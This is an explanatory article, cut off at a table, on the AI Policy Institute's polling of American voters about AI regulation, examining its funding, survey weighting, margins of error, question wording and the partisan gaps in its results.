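# AI Policy Institute polling on partisanship and the politics of AI regulation

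## What the AI Policy Institute is and how it polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American non-profit that polls US voters about advanced artificial intelligence and uses the results to argue for government regulation. It launched in August 2023 under Daniel Colson, who still runs it. Federal lawmakers have not settled whether developers of the most capable AI systems must submit them for safety review before release, or whether states may write their own AI rules. Republicans usually favour less regulation of business than Democrats do. AIPI claims that AI is an exception, with voters in both parties wanting binding rules, and that politicians who ignore them run an electoral risk. Much of the evidence for this claim comes from surveys that AIPI wrote and ran itself.

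Colson had earlier co-founded Reserve, a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation, and had researched military theory and catastrophic risk. The launch release, AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, openly states the purpose of the polling. In it, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that the new body would "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns", so it had settled on a conclusion before the polling began. It focused more on policies to prevent catastrophe, up to human extinction, than on policies about jobs. AIPI repeated this text in its releases through 2024, along with an admission that AI did not yet matter much to voters.

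The AI Policy Institute uses a more neutral tone on its current website, where it calls itself an "independent research organization". Its aim has changed less. In a 2026 appeal to donors, it described its work as informing policymakers and "helping align political incentives", in part by using polls to show elected officials what voters prefer.

AIPI's best-documented funder is Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and who funds much work on AI risk through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,635,000 for AIPI, the second-largest sum on the list. Tallinn's grant the year before was $142,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute*. In the donor appeal, AIPI put its charitable income over twelve months at about $2.3 million. Unnamed individual donors presumably gave the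 part that did not come from Tallinn. AIPI spent $1.12 million in 2025 and budgeted $3.87 million for 2026, with about a quarter of the 2026 budget for polling, research and events.

Colson also founded and directs the AI Policy Network, which AIPI describes as a separate "advocacy and lobbying non-profit". US tax law explains why there are two organizations. A charity such as AIPI can take tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits, while a "social welfare organization", as a lobbying registration filed with the U.S. Senate describes the Network, may lobby without limit. The two share senior staff, so the same people lead both the polling and the lobbying. Mark Beall, AIPI's president, is also the Network's president of government affairs and handles its dealings with Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. Peter Wildeford heads policy at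 both, and MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, confirms his Network role. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, which published polls of contested seats in early 2026, Beall commented on the results under his Network title and spoke of "our polling".

### How AIPI makes a poll

The June 2026 survey is a good example because AIPI explained its method in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and published the full results alongside the report.

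AIPI wrote the questionnaire and then found respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace that connects pollsters with opt-in web panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to take online surveys. On 10 and 11 June, 1,007 likely voters answered. They were not a random sample of the electorate. People who volunteer for surveys may differ from people who don't, so a pollster using an opt-in panel has to correct for that afterwards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports an AI survey from the same year that used a "probability-based" panel, where the organisers choose at random whom to invite.

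AIPI first corrected for careless responses. It included attention checks, which are questions that identify people who click without reading. It kept the respondents who failed them but gave their answers less weight.

AIPI then weighted the responses by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample would match the electorate. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list 55 Hispanic respondents, about 5% of the sample, and 185 Black respondents, about 18%. In the weighted figures of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), each group makes up 11%. The average Hispanic respondent therefore counted for about two people, and the average Black respondent for about six-tenths of one. The raw sample also had more Harris voters than Trump voters, 394 to 368, though Trump won the popular vote.

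AIPI added age to its poll weighting fairly recently. Its California polls of July and September 2024 were not weighted by age, but the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), from January of that year, lists age among the weights. The omission could matter, since in June 2026 voters' worry about AI differed more by age than by any other demographic trait.

Most of the policy questions were forced choices, in which respondents read two positions and picked one or answered "not sure". AIPI says its rule is to pair each option with its strongest objection. On some topics, it also ran split-sample experiments, showing different groups of respondents different wordings of the same issue. The gap between the groups' answers gives an idea of how much the wording matters.

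AIPI also published the toplines (results for the whole sample) and 82 pages of crosstabs (the same results by party, race, age and so on). These let readers check AIPI's summaries, which are not always reliable. The 2023 launch release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% near the top and 86% further down. It also gives the share of voters who want to slow AI development as 72%, but AIPI's home page now gives 82%. This looks like a copying error, since several figures next to it match the 2023 ones.

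### Margin of error and design effect

A margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or about 98/√*n* percentage points.

A random sample of 1,021 people has a margin of error of about ±3.1 percentage points (98/√1,021). The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* of January 2024 had 1,021 respondents but a margin of ±5.1. After weighting, their answers held as much information as about 370 answers from a true random sample, since (98/5.1)² ≈ 370. The ratio of 1,021 to 370, about 2.8, is the design effect.

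The loss of precision comes from counting some respondents more than others, which makes the result depend on effectively fewer people than were surveyed. For weights that average 1, the design effect is usually approximated as 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. The weights in YouGov's *AI Technologies*, a 2023 survey of 1,000 adults, ranged from 0.16 to 6.5 with a standard deviation of 0.599. The design effect should therefore be about 1.36 and the margin of error 3.1 × √1.36, or ±3.6 percentage points, which matches the margin YouGov reported.

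The table below applies the same arithmetic to four AIPI polls. The last row is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, from summer 2026, which reports the design effect directly.

| Poll | Respondents | Reported margin | Equivalent random sample | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, run by YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 | 1.1 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2024 | 1,021 | ±5.1 | about 370 | 2.8 |
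| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | 1,228 | ±3.5 | about 780 | 1.6 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 545 | 1.8 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.48 | about 790 | 1.67 |

By this measure the January 2024 sample needed a great deal of repair, and the recent ones are unremarkable.

Party breakdowns are less precise than the headline figures. The June 2026 sample had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If the design effect is the same within each party, the margin of error on an evenly split question is about ±7 points for each party and about ±10 for the difference between them. The margin on the difference falls to about ±7 when around 85% of both parties agree.

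The formula assumes that a poll is free of the two errors that worry critics most, a panel unlike the electorate and a question that pushes people towards an answer.

### The objection that an advocate writes the questions

AIPI supports AI regulation, and it writes the questions behind its reports that the public does too. Even an honest pollster who finds one side's case obviously stronger will tend to word that side more persuasively. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticizes a survey by a different AI pollster, Blue Rose Research, as "built on leading questions and false choices". AIPI's questions are open to a milder version of this criticism. In June 2026, its "guardrails" option specified measures to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while its no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.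 An opponent of regulation would probably have described the no-regulation position in more appealing terms.

AIPI has two replies. One is that in 2023, according to the June 2026 report, it paid YouGov to ask a set of its questions again, with identical wording and the same target population, and the results "tracked closely". The report gives no figures for the comparison, so readers can't check how close the results were. Even a close match tests only the panel, because a leading question would skew YouGov's results in the same way. YouGov also recruits from an opt-in panel, so the comparison would miss any fault common to such panels. The check is now three years old and predates AIPI's weighting by age.

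A comparison of 2023 polls by AI Impacts, a research group, shows how much wording can matter, whoever does the fieldwork. When the pollster Public First offered three answers on the pace of AI development, 33% chose slowing down, 39% chose "around the same pace" and 11% chose speeding up. In AIPI's launch poll, which YouGov itself conducted, 72% favored slowing down and 8% favored speeding up.

The other reply does address wording, and it grew out of a 2024 fight over SB 1047. This California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and exposed them to lawsuits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both sides conducted polls while the bill was pending.

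AIPI polled first, in July, with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, publicised the survey in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Respondents read that the bill's supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that its opponents expected harm to innovation and small developers, thought the supporters were "fear mongering", and objected that the bill would "needlessly create red tape". This wording makes the opponents sound rather bad-tempered. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of early August gave voters a similar pair of arguments and criticised changes to the bill that the AI company Anthropic had proposed.

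A few days later, the polling firm Bold Decision ran a survey that was slanted much more heavily in the opposite direction. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that respondents first read that AI might bring California up to 11 million jobs, and then that SB 1047 could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question contained no argument for the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post supporting the bill, called it "a biased poll".

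In September AIPI improved its method by writing a questionnaire with an opponent of SB 1047, Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and author of the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. The headline of the AI Policy Institute's release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, calls him an "Anti-Bill Economist". His biography in the release lists policy posts and writing on AI, political theory and public finance, but no post as an economist, so "policy analyst" is more accurate. He did oppose the bill, and after the veto he described it as "biting off more than it could chew", according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sat on the board. AIPI acknowledged in the release that its earlier polling had drawn criticism, but didn't name the critics or their complaint. The July wording suggests what the complaint may have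 been.

With Ball involved, the question presented the opponents' case much better. It replaced the accusation of fear mongering with the argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone may download and modify), which opponents consider essential for competition and even for safety research. The question also stated that the bill would create a new state board and let the attorney general sue.

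| Share of California respondents | July, AI Policy Institute | August, AI Policy Institute | August, Rosenblatt | September, AI Policy Institute with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the bill | 59% | 65% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose it | 20% | 25% | 46% | 25% |
| Agree more with supporters' arguments | 57% | 70% | not asked | 54% |
| Agree more with opponents' arguments | 16% | 16% | not asked | 28% |

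The fairer wording did not change the results on the main question by more than the margin of error, and 53% of Republicans still backed the bill. This is the best available evidence that AIPI's headline result on SB 1047 did not depend on a slanted question. But on the argument question, where one of the bill's opponents had helped write the case against it, the share siding with opponents rose from 16% to 28%, and the supporters' lead fell from 54 points in August to 26.

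Answers about who should regulate varied even more between polls. In July, AIPI asked whether California should lead on regulation or avoid "harsh regulations", and respondents preferred leading by 57% to 16%. In the joint poll, the alternative was leaving the matter to the federal government, and the margin for California leading narrowed to 47% against 34%. Bold Decision asked whether policy was best handled at the federal or the state level, and respondents chose the federal level by 51% to 25%. Many Californians seem to have had no settled view of the bill and to have formed one from whatever information the question contained. Even within AIPI's July poll, 59% supported SB 1047 but only 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it, with 38% unsure.

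The joint poll tested the question wording but not the sample, the reverse of the YouGov exercise. AIPI again used web panels and did not weight by age. The poll also covered only one bill in one state. AIPI developed and reviewed the June 2026 questions internally, without an opponent's involvement.

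## What the polls show about Republicans and Democrats

In AIPI's June 2026 survey, most Republicans and most Democrats favored regulation on almost every question. On the central question, respondents chose between no regulation and "guardrails," AIPI's word for mandatory safety and security standards for developers of advanced AI. Overall, 78% chose guardrails, including 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, and 8% chose no regulation.

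Two more questions asked about a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research had shown it to be safe. Respondents preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than support for a ban. That seems right, since only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was guardrails.

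The highest figures came from three statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. Of all respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The third statement, with 84% agreement, combined the claims that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. AIPI gave no counterargument to any of the three, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. An off switch also sounds as if it would have no drawbacks. These answers show that the ideas appeal to people, but they don't measure what people would give up for them.

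The table below gives results by party for the policy questions, except those on data centers and state laws. The percentages are for the option named first.

| June 2026 question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | D+17 |
| Formal safety review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% | D+12 |
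| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 74% | 62% | D+12 |
| Required review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | D+8 |
| Government-led safety standards, or company-led | 62% | 67% | 61% | D+6 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 55% | 49% | D+6 |
| Guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% | D+5 |
| Guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% | D+5 |
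| Congress should address loss of control | 84% | 87% | 82% | D+5 |
| Keep AI from America's enemies, or free developers to innovate | 71% | 77% | 74% | D+3 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | 82% | 84% | 83% | D+1 |
| Put the federal AI testing office into law | 64% | 67% | 66% | D+1 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Formal safety review by executive order | 65% | 64% | 66% | R+2 |
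| Protection for AI whistleblowers | 69% | 68% | 70% | R+2 |
| Guardrails, or a temporary ban | 66% | 64% | 69% | R+5 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 70% | 65% | 71% | R+6 |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% | R+9 |
| Export controls on AI to adversary nations | 64% | 61% | 72% | R+11 |

AIPI also asked about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules. Only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Another 20% of respondents would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". AIPI combines the last two groups to conclude that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% seem willing to let a federal law eventually replace state rules, which is what many supporters of preemption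 propose. The responses show that voters dislike blocking the states while Congress does nothing, but they are much weaker evidence of how voters would view a deal that combines preemption with federal standards.

A May 2025 poll found similar opposition among Republicans, though its wording favored that result. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 68% of Republicans endorsed a statement that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology because stopping them could roll back online protections for children.

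### Are the differences "negligible"?

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) titled its section on party "Partisan differences are negligible" and gave the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls. But its own toplines show wider gaps. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation, and 12 points more likely to choose safety review on two other questions. The gaps on two of the data-center questions were also wider than 11 points.

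A USA Today story, republished as the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reported one of the 12-point gaps, with 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supporting a "formal review process". AIPI's report gives 64% and 66% for what sounds like the same policy. Both pairs are correct because AIPI asked about formal review twice. In the version the story used, AIPI compared AI review to the approval of new drugs and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. In the other, AIPI told respondents that White House officials were considering an executive order and asked whether they supported or opposed such a review. Republican support hardly differed between the two questions, but Democratic support was 12 points lower in the version that mentioned the White House.

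AIPI also overstated Republican support in a chart headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The heading is false. The chart shows eight measures, with support from 66% to 77%, but leaves out others, including required review (62%), government-led standards (61%) and shared standards with other countries (49%). AIPI wasn't hiding the last two figures, which it printed in another chart a page earlier. Even on shared standards, more Republicans were in favor than opposed (49% to 33%).

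The margin of error on a gap between the parties is up to about ±10 points, which makes the small gaps hard to interpret. When the choice was between guardrails and no regulation, support for guardrails was 5 points higher among Democrats, with a margin of about ±8. True support could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points higher among Democrats to 3 points higher among Republicans. The survey therefore can't establish either that the parties differ on guardrails or that the difference is negligible.

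Four gaps in the table exceed their margins of error of between ±9 and ±10 points: the gap on the ban, the two 12-point gaps on safety review, and the gap on export controls. Across 19 questions, chance alone would produce about one such result on average, so at least some of these differences are probably real.

Most national polls have this problem. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, lists margins of ±5.4 percentage points for Democrats and ±6.0 for Republicans in a sample of 1,165. The margin on the gap between the parties is therefore about ±8. A much larger sample helps only somewhat. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January survey of competitive House districts, had 2,830 respondents and an overall margin of ±2.4. If a third of the respondents belonged to each party, the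 margin on a partisan gap would still be about ±6.

### How wording and trade-offs change the gap

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%. AIPI acknowledges on its website that the size of the majority "depends on the question", and the partisan gap does too. In all five questions that made people choose between oversight and a lighter approach, Democrats favored oversight more than Republicans did, by an average of about 9 points. In the three questions that asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal, Republican support matched or exceeded Democratic support, and was about 4 points higher on average.

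An unusual sample can't easily explain this reversal, because the same people answered all eight questions. AIPI's description of the survey mentions split-sample experiments, but its crosstabs list the full sample of about 1,007 for each question. A drawback of asking everyone all eight questions is that respondents who had just chosen safety review may have wanted to stay consistent on the next one.

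The most likely explanation is that the question formats gave people different things to consider. The forced-choice questions offered an alternative that many Republicans would like, such as "helping American companies develop AI quickly". Two of the three single-proposal questions attributed the policy to the federal government or the White House, both under Trump at the time, and included critics' warnings about too much government influence or control. In the sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of Trump's performance as president. Some of the 28% of Democrats who opposed national-security testing may have done so because of who would run the tests, though AIPI did not test this.

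Republicans are also more supportive than Democrats of rules directed at foreign rivals. A week after the June survey, AIPI polled 1,023 likely voters about three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. AIPI's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Republicans were more supportive of all three. The gap was widest on the MATCH Act, which would require allied countries to match American controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats supported it.

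Republicans were more enthusiastic about the MATCH Act than about shared safety standards with other countries, which 49% backed. Cooperation with allies seems popular among Republicans when the US sets the terms and China is the target. Fox News (2026) found a sharper partisan split in May when it asked whether the US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. AIPI found a gap of only 6 points on international standards, but its question did not offer "acting independently" as a choice.

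Answers about competition with China also depend heavily on whether the question links national security to caution or to speed. In an AIPI poll that Time reported in 2024, 75% of each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely powerful AI. The question described caution as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent worried about China had a reason to choose it. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) instead asked voters to choose between putting safety and regulation first, even if China then developed AI faster, and beating China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters put safety first. A single figure for "Republicans" conceals this disagreement within the party's coalition.

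America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found a similar effect in June 2024. Before any mention of China, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support for these limits weakened when respondents considered that China might take the lead, but still only a minority favored rapid development.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a method better suited to such trade-offs. It briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments from both sides before asking them to decide. In a 2024 survey described by Lewitus and Thomas, who work for an affiliated group, 81% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans favored a new federal agency for AI, and 82% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans favored government audits of AI systems. Respondents to a later survey, covered in the University of Maryland's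 *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both parties still favored all five proposals for domestic regulation.

The Maryland results are probably the best evidence that Republican support for AI regulation is not just a product of how AIPI words its questions. They also show gaps between the parties of 8 and 13 points on the 2024 proposals, which are hard to call negligible.

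Other pollsters have found similar results. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the conservative Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people, concentrating on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, and found that most supported robust AI regulation. In April 2025, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts found that apprehension about AI was fairly similar in both parties, as they reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In their poll, 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity.

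### What happens when a party cue enters the question

A party cue is a mention of a politician or party that tells people where their own side stands. Most of AIPI's questions contain no explicit cue, but voters get cues constantly in real political arguments.

The Biden administration created the federal AI testing office as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Polls from before and after the change allow a rough comparison of support by party. In an AIPI poll on 19–21 January 2025, as Trump was returning to the presidency, 63% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans supported putting the institute into law, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. By June 2026, support was 67% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans.

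Republican support had risen by 18 points, too much for sampling error to explain easily. The change of administration and of the office's name is a plausible cause. But the June 2026 question also emphasized threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, which may have attracted Republicans whatever the office was called.

The parties moved apart on the ban over the same period. In January 2025, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. On a similar question in June 2026, the figures were 73% and 56%. In January 2025, 74% of each party also chose guardrails, in a version that included a requirement for approval from a government board. Democrats may have come to associate unregulated AI with Trump, though worry about AI also grew among voters as a whole, from 50% to 56%.

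A question can also carry a partisan cue without naming anyone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little about AI. This 24-point gap is wider than any in AIPI's June survey. But answers to this question partly reflect what people think of those running the government, and Republicans had reason to be more forgiving because their party was in power.

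The clearest sign of what a cue can do came on September 29, 2026, when Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

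About three in four likely voters supported the Accord in an AI Policy Institute poll, including 88% of Republicans, 72% of independents and 60% of Democrats. The 28-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is far wider than any partisan gap in the June survey. The Accord relies on companies to regulate themselves, whereas in June only 24% of Republicans preferred voluntary review to required review.

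This was not a controlled test of Trump's influence, because the Accord differs from the June proposals in substance as well as in who backs it. A controlled test would describe the same pledge to everyone and mention Trump to only half of them. AIPI's summary also omits the wording of the question. The two results are compatible, since a voter can welcome a voluntary pledge and still want a law. The substance evidently mattered too, since 60% of Democrats supported an agreement signed by a president whom nearly all of them disapprove of.

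Still, the Accord result complicates AIPI's argument about electoral risk. Most Republicans prefer binding rules when a pollster offers them a choice without mentioning Trump, but nearly nine in ten approve of a voluntary arrangement when Trump offers it. A Republican politician who follows him therefore has little reason to expect a backlash from the party's voters.

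## Polls about candidates, from 2024 to the 2026 battlegrounds

Popular support for regulation puts pressure on politicians only if it can win or lose them votes. AIPI has argued since its launch that it can, in roughly these steps:

1. Large majorities of voters, Republicans included, want the government to regulate AI.
2. Neither party owns the issue, so a candidate of either party can take it up.
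3. AI will matter more to voters as the technology advances.
4. A candidate who backs rules will therefore gain votes, and one who opposes them will lose votes.

In its January and June 2024 releases, AIPI wrote that politicians "are incentivized to support AI slowdown policies" because most voters favor such policies. This argument was partly a forecast, since AIPI conceded in the same releases that AI did not yet matter much to voters.

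### The January 2024 poll

On January 15, 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,021 voters to choose between two hypothetical candidates in their district. One wanted to regulate AI because its risks were so large, and the other wanted a hands-off policy because the economic benefits could be so significant. Voters preferred the first by 76% to 24%, and 71% of Republicans agreed. If Republicans made up a third of the sample, the margin of error on their figure was about ±8 points, which still leaves a Republican majority for the first candidate.

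The two shares add up to 100%, which suggests that AIPI offered no "not sure" answer or left it out of the results. Voters with no opinion may have had to pick a candidate. It's unclear how much this raised the 76%, but another pair of results suggests that the effect may have been small. *Vast Majority of US voters … Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, an earlier AIPI release, reported that 75% of voters said the government should do more to regulate AI, 18% said it had done enough and 6% said it had done too much. In January, when the choice was only between more and less, the figures were 77% and 23%, so removing the middle answer made the minority look larger but barely changed the majority.

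AIPI's evidence that neither party owned the issue was weaker. Asked whom they trusted more on AI, 32% of voters chose Joe Biden, 29% chose Donald Trump, 3% trusted both equally and 36% were not sure. Colson read this as a "lack of voter polarization." But a polarized electorate would also produce a near tie if each side named its own leader. The share who were not sure is better evidence for his view, though independents were more likely to be unsure (49%) than Republicans (34%) or Democrats (25%).

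Other pollsters found similar doubts about both parties. In April 2024, Elon University in North Carolina and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,020 adults from a randomly recruited panel (Elon University, 2024). About a quarter or more thought neither Biden nor Trump would do a better job on AI and related technology issues. Two years later, Allan Smith reported for NBC News that voters still thought neither party was handling AI policy well (*Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, 2026). Voters can still come to trust one party more on such an issue, however. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI policymaking in Congress, describes bipartisan opportunities between 2017 and 2022 that narrowed as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over and as lobbying became more coordinated.

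The January poll also found that 55% of voters wanted the parties to pass AI legislation together, while 14% wanted Democrats to act alone and 12% wanted Republicans to do so. AIPI's release gives the share who preferred a joint effort among Democrats (58%) and independents (63%) but not among Republicans. Since both figures are above 55%, the Republican figure must have been below it, probably in the mid-40s.

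AIPI based its claim that AI would grow in importance on voters' own predictions. 73% expected AI to become a more important political issue for them, and 27% expected it to become less important. People are not especially good at predicting what will decide their future votes, and these two answers don't allow for "about the same."

AIPI then showed respondents quotations about AI from politicians, without naming the speakers, and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Respondents reacted worst to remarks dismissing concerns about AI by Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas. They responded well to politicians of both parties who spoke of responsible regulation. Hiding the names stops people from simply backing their own side, which makes this a good test of a message but a poor predictor of votes, because Texans who vote for or against Cruz know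 who he is.

The Institute for Family Studies used the same technique two years later. It found that 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI builders must "cultivate moral discernment," and 44% agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Voters were split on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, did better with his call to cut red tape so that American companies could win, with 35% agreeing and 21% disagreeing. Opposition to regulation evidently wins more support when politicians present it as helping American companies than when they dismiss the risks.

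### The 2024 campaign

A candidate who opposes AI regulation will probably argue that it would let China win. In late June 2024, AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans on this point for Time (margin of error ±3.4 points). In each party, 75% preferred a careful approach. Half of voters wanted the US to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while only 23% wanted the US to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage. Colson concluded that voters wanted a "third way" between stopping AI and giving industry free rein.

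The finding has held up fairly well. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful development and two in ten favored moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the US lost its lead as a result.

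AIPI's next poll, in July 2024, asked nearly 1,000 people what Trump should do about AI in a second term. AIPI gave the results to Politico's technology newsletter, which described them in *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024). Among both Biden voters and Trump voters, 48% put keeping Americans safe from AI ahead of beating China. Safety led by 15 points overall, a much smaller lead than caution had in June, when the cautious option also included keeping dangerous tools from foreign adversaries.

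The poll offered three levels of strictness:

| What Trump should do about AI rules, July 2024 | All | Biden voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as strict as possible | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| Remove barriers, but add rules to ensure safety | 38% | 35% | 44% |
| Remove all regulations | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The two camps look very similar, but the most popular option in both was a middle one that combined deregulation with safety rules. A candidate could satisfy the voters who chose it with a wide range of policies. Another 29% of respondents were not sure.

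The parties were more divided over an actual policy dispute, whether to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. The order, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models, among other things, to share safety test results with the government. Soon afterward, 64% of Republicans supported it, according to the AI Policy Institute. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "radical leftwing ideas," as quoted in *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024), from the news site Broadband Breakfast. In the institute's poll that month, 43% of Republicans favored repeal, 20 points higher than the share of Democrats who did.

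Robertson found the 43% lower than one might expect, and most Republicans had indeed not adopted their party's position. But the figure also suggests that Republican opinion had moved toward that position. In 2023 at most 36% of Republicans opposed the order, counting everyone who did not support it, and the true figure was probably well below that. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but party cues usually move opinion in this direction.

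Most of Trump's voters did not support two positions on AI that he and his running mate, JD Vance, had taken. Trump had backed easier rules on power generation for AI, but only 33% of his voters wanted them and 37% were opposed. Only 31% agreed with Vance that open-source AI was a remedy for political bias.

After Trump won, AIPI looked for support for regulation within his coalition. In *Voters Strongly Back Elon Musk's Balanced Approach to AI Development Under Trump Administration*, it reported that voters preferred Elon Musk's approach to that of Andreessen, who had also backed Trump, by 62% to 11%. AIPI described Musk's approach as building AI infrastructure while managing catastrophic risks, and Andreessen's as hands-off. The comparison was lopsided because only Musk's option offered both growth and safety. It also attached a famous name to each policy, so the result can't show how much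 the names or the policies contributed.

### The 2026 battleground polls

In early 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed likely voters in places where small shifts in the vote could decide who controlled Congress. From January 17 to 21 it surveyed 2,830 in ten toss-up House districts, and from February 2 to 8 it surveyed another 3,969 in eight states: Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Ohio. In both groups 81% chose guardrails, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states chose no regulation.

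These polls differ from the 2024 candidate poll more than their battleground setting suggests. The House questionnaire covered policies and national figures such as Trump and Vance, but not a candidate's position on AI or how people planned to vote for Congress. The polls show that battleground voters want guardrails about as much as voters nationally, 78% of whom chose them in June, but not that any battleground voters would switch candidates to get them.

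The results also pool very different places. The ten districts averaged 283 respondents. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error for a typical district would be about ±8 points on an evenly split question, too wide to guide one campaign. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, used larger local samples, with 400 to 592 people in each of 28 competitive districts and at least 600 in each of 11 states. The program's director, Steven Kull, reported in *Common Ground 2026* that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on an active federal role in regulating AI.

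AIPI's release left out the questions that divided voters most. The AI Policy Institute published them in the full House results:

| Ten House districts, January 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
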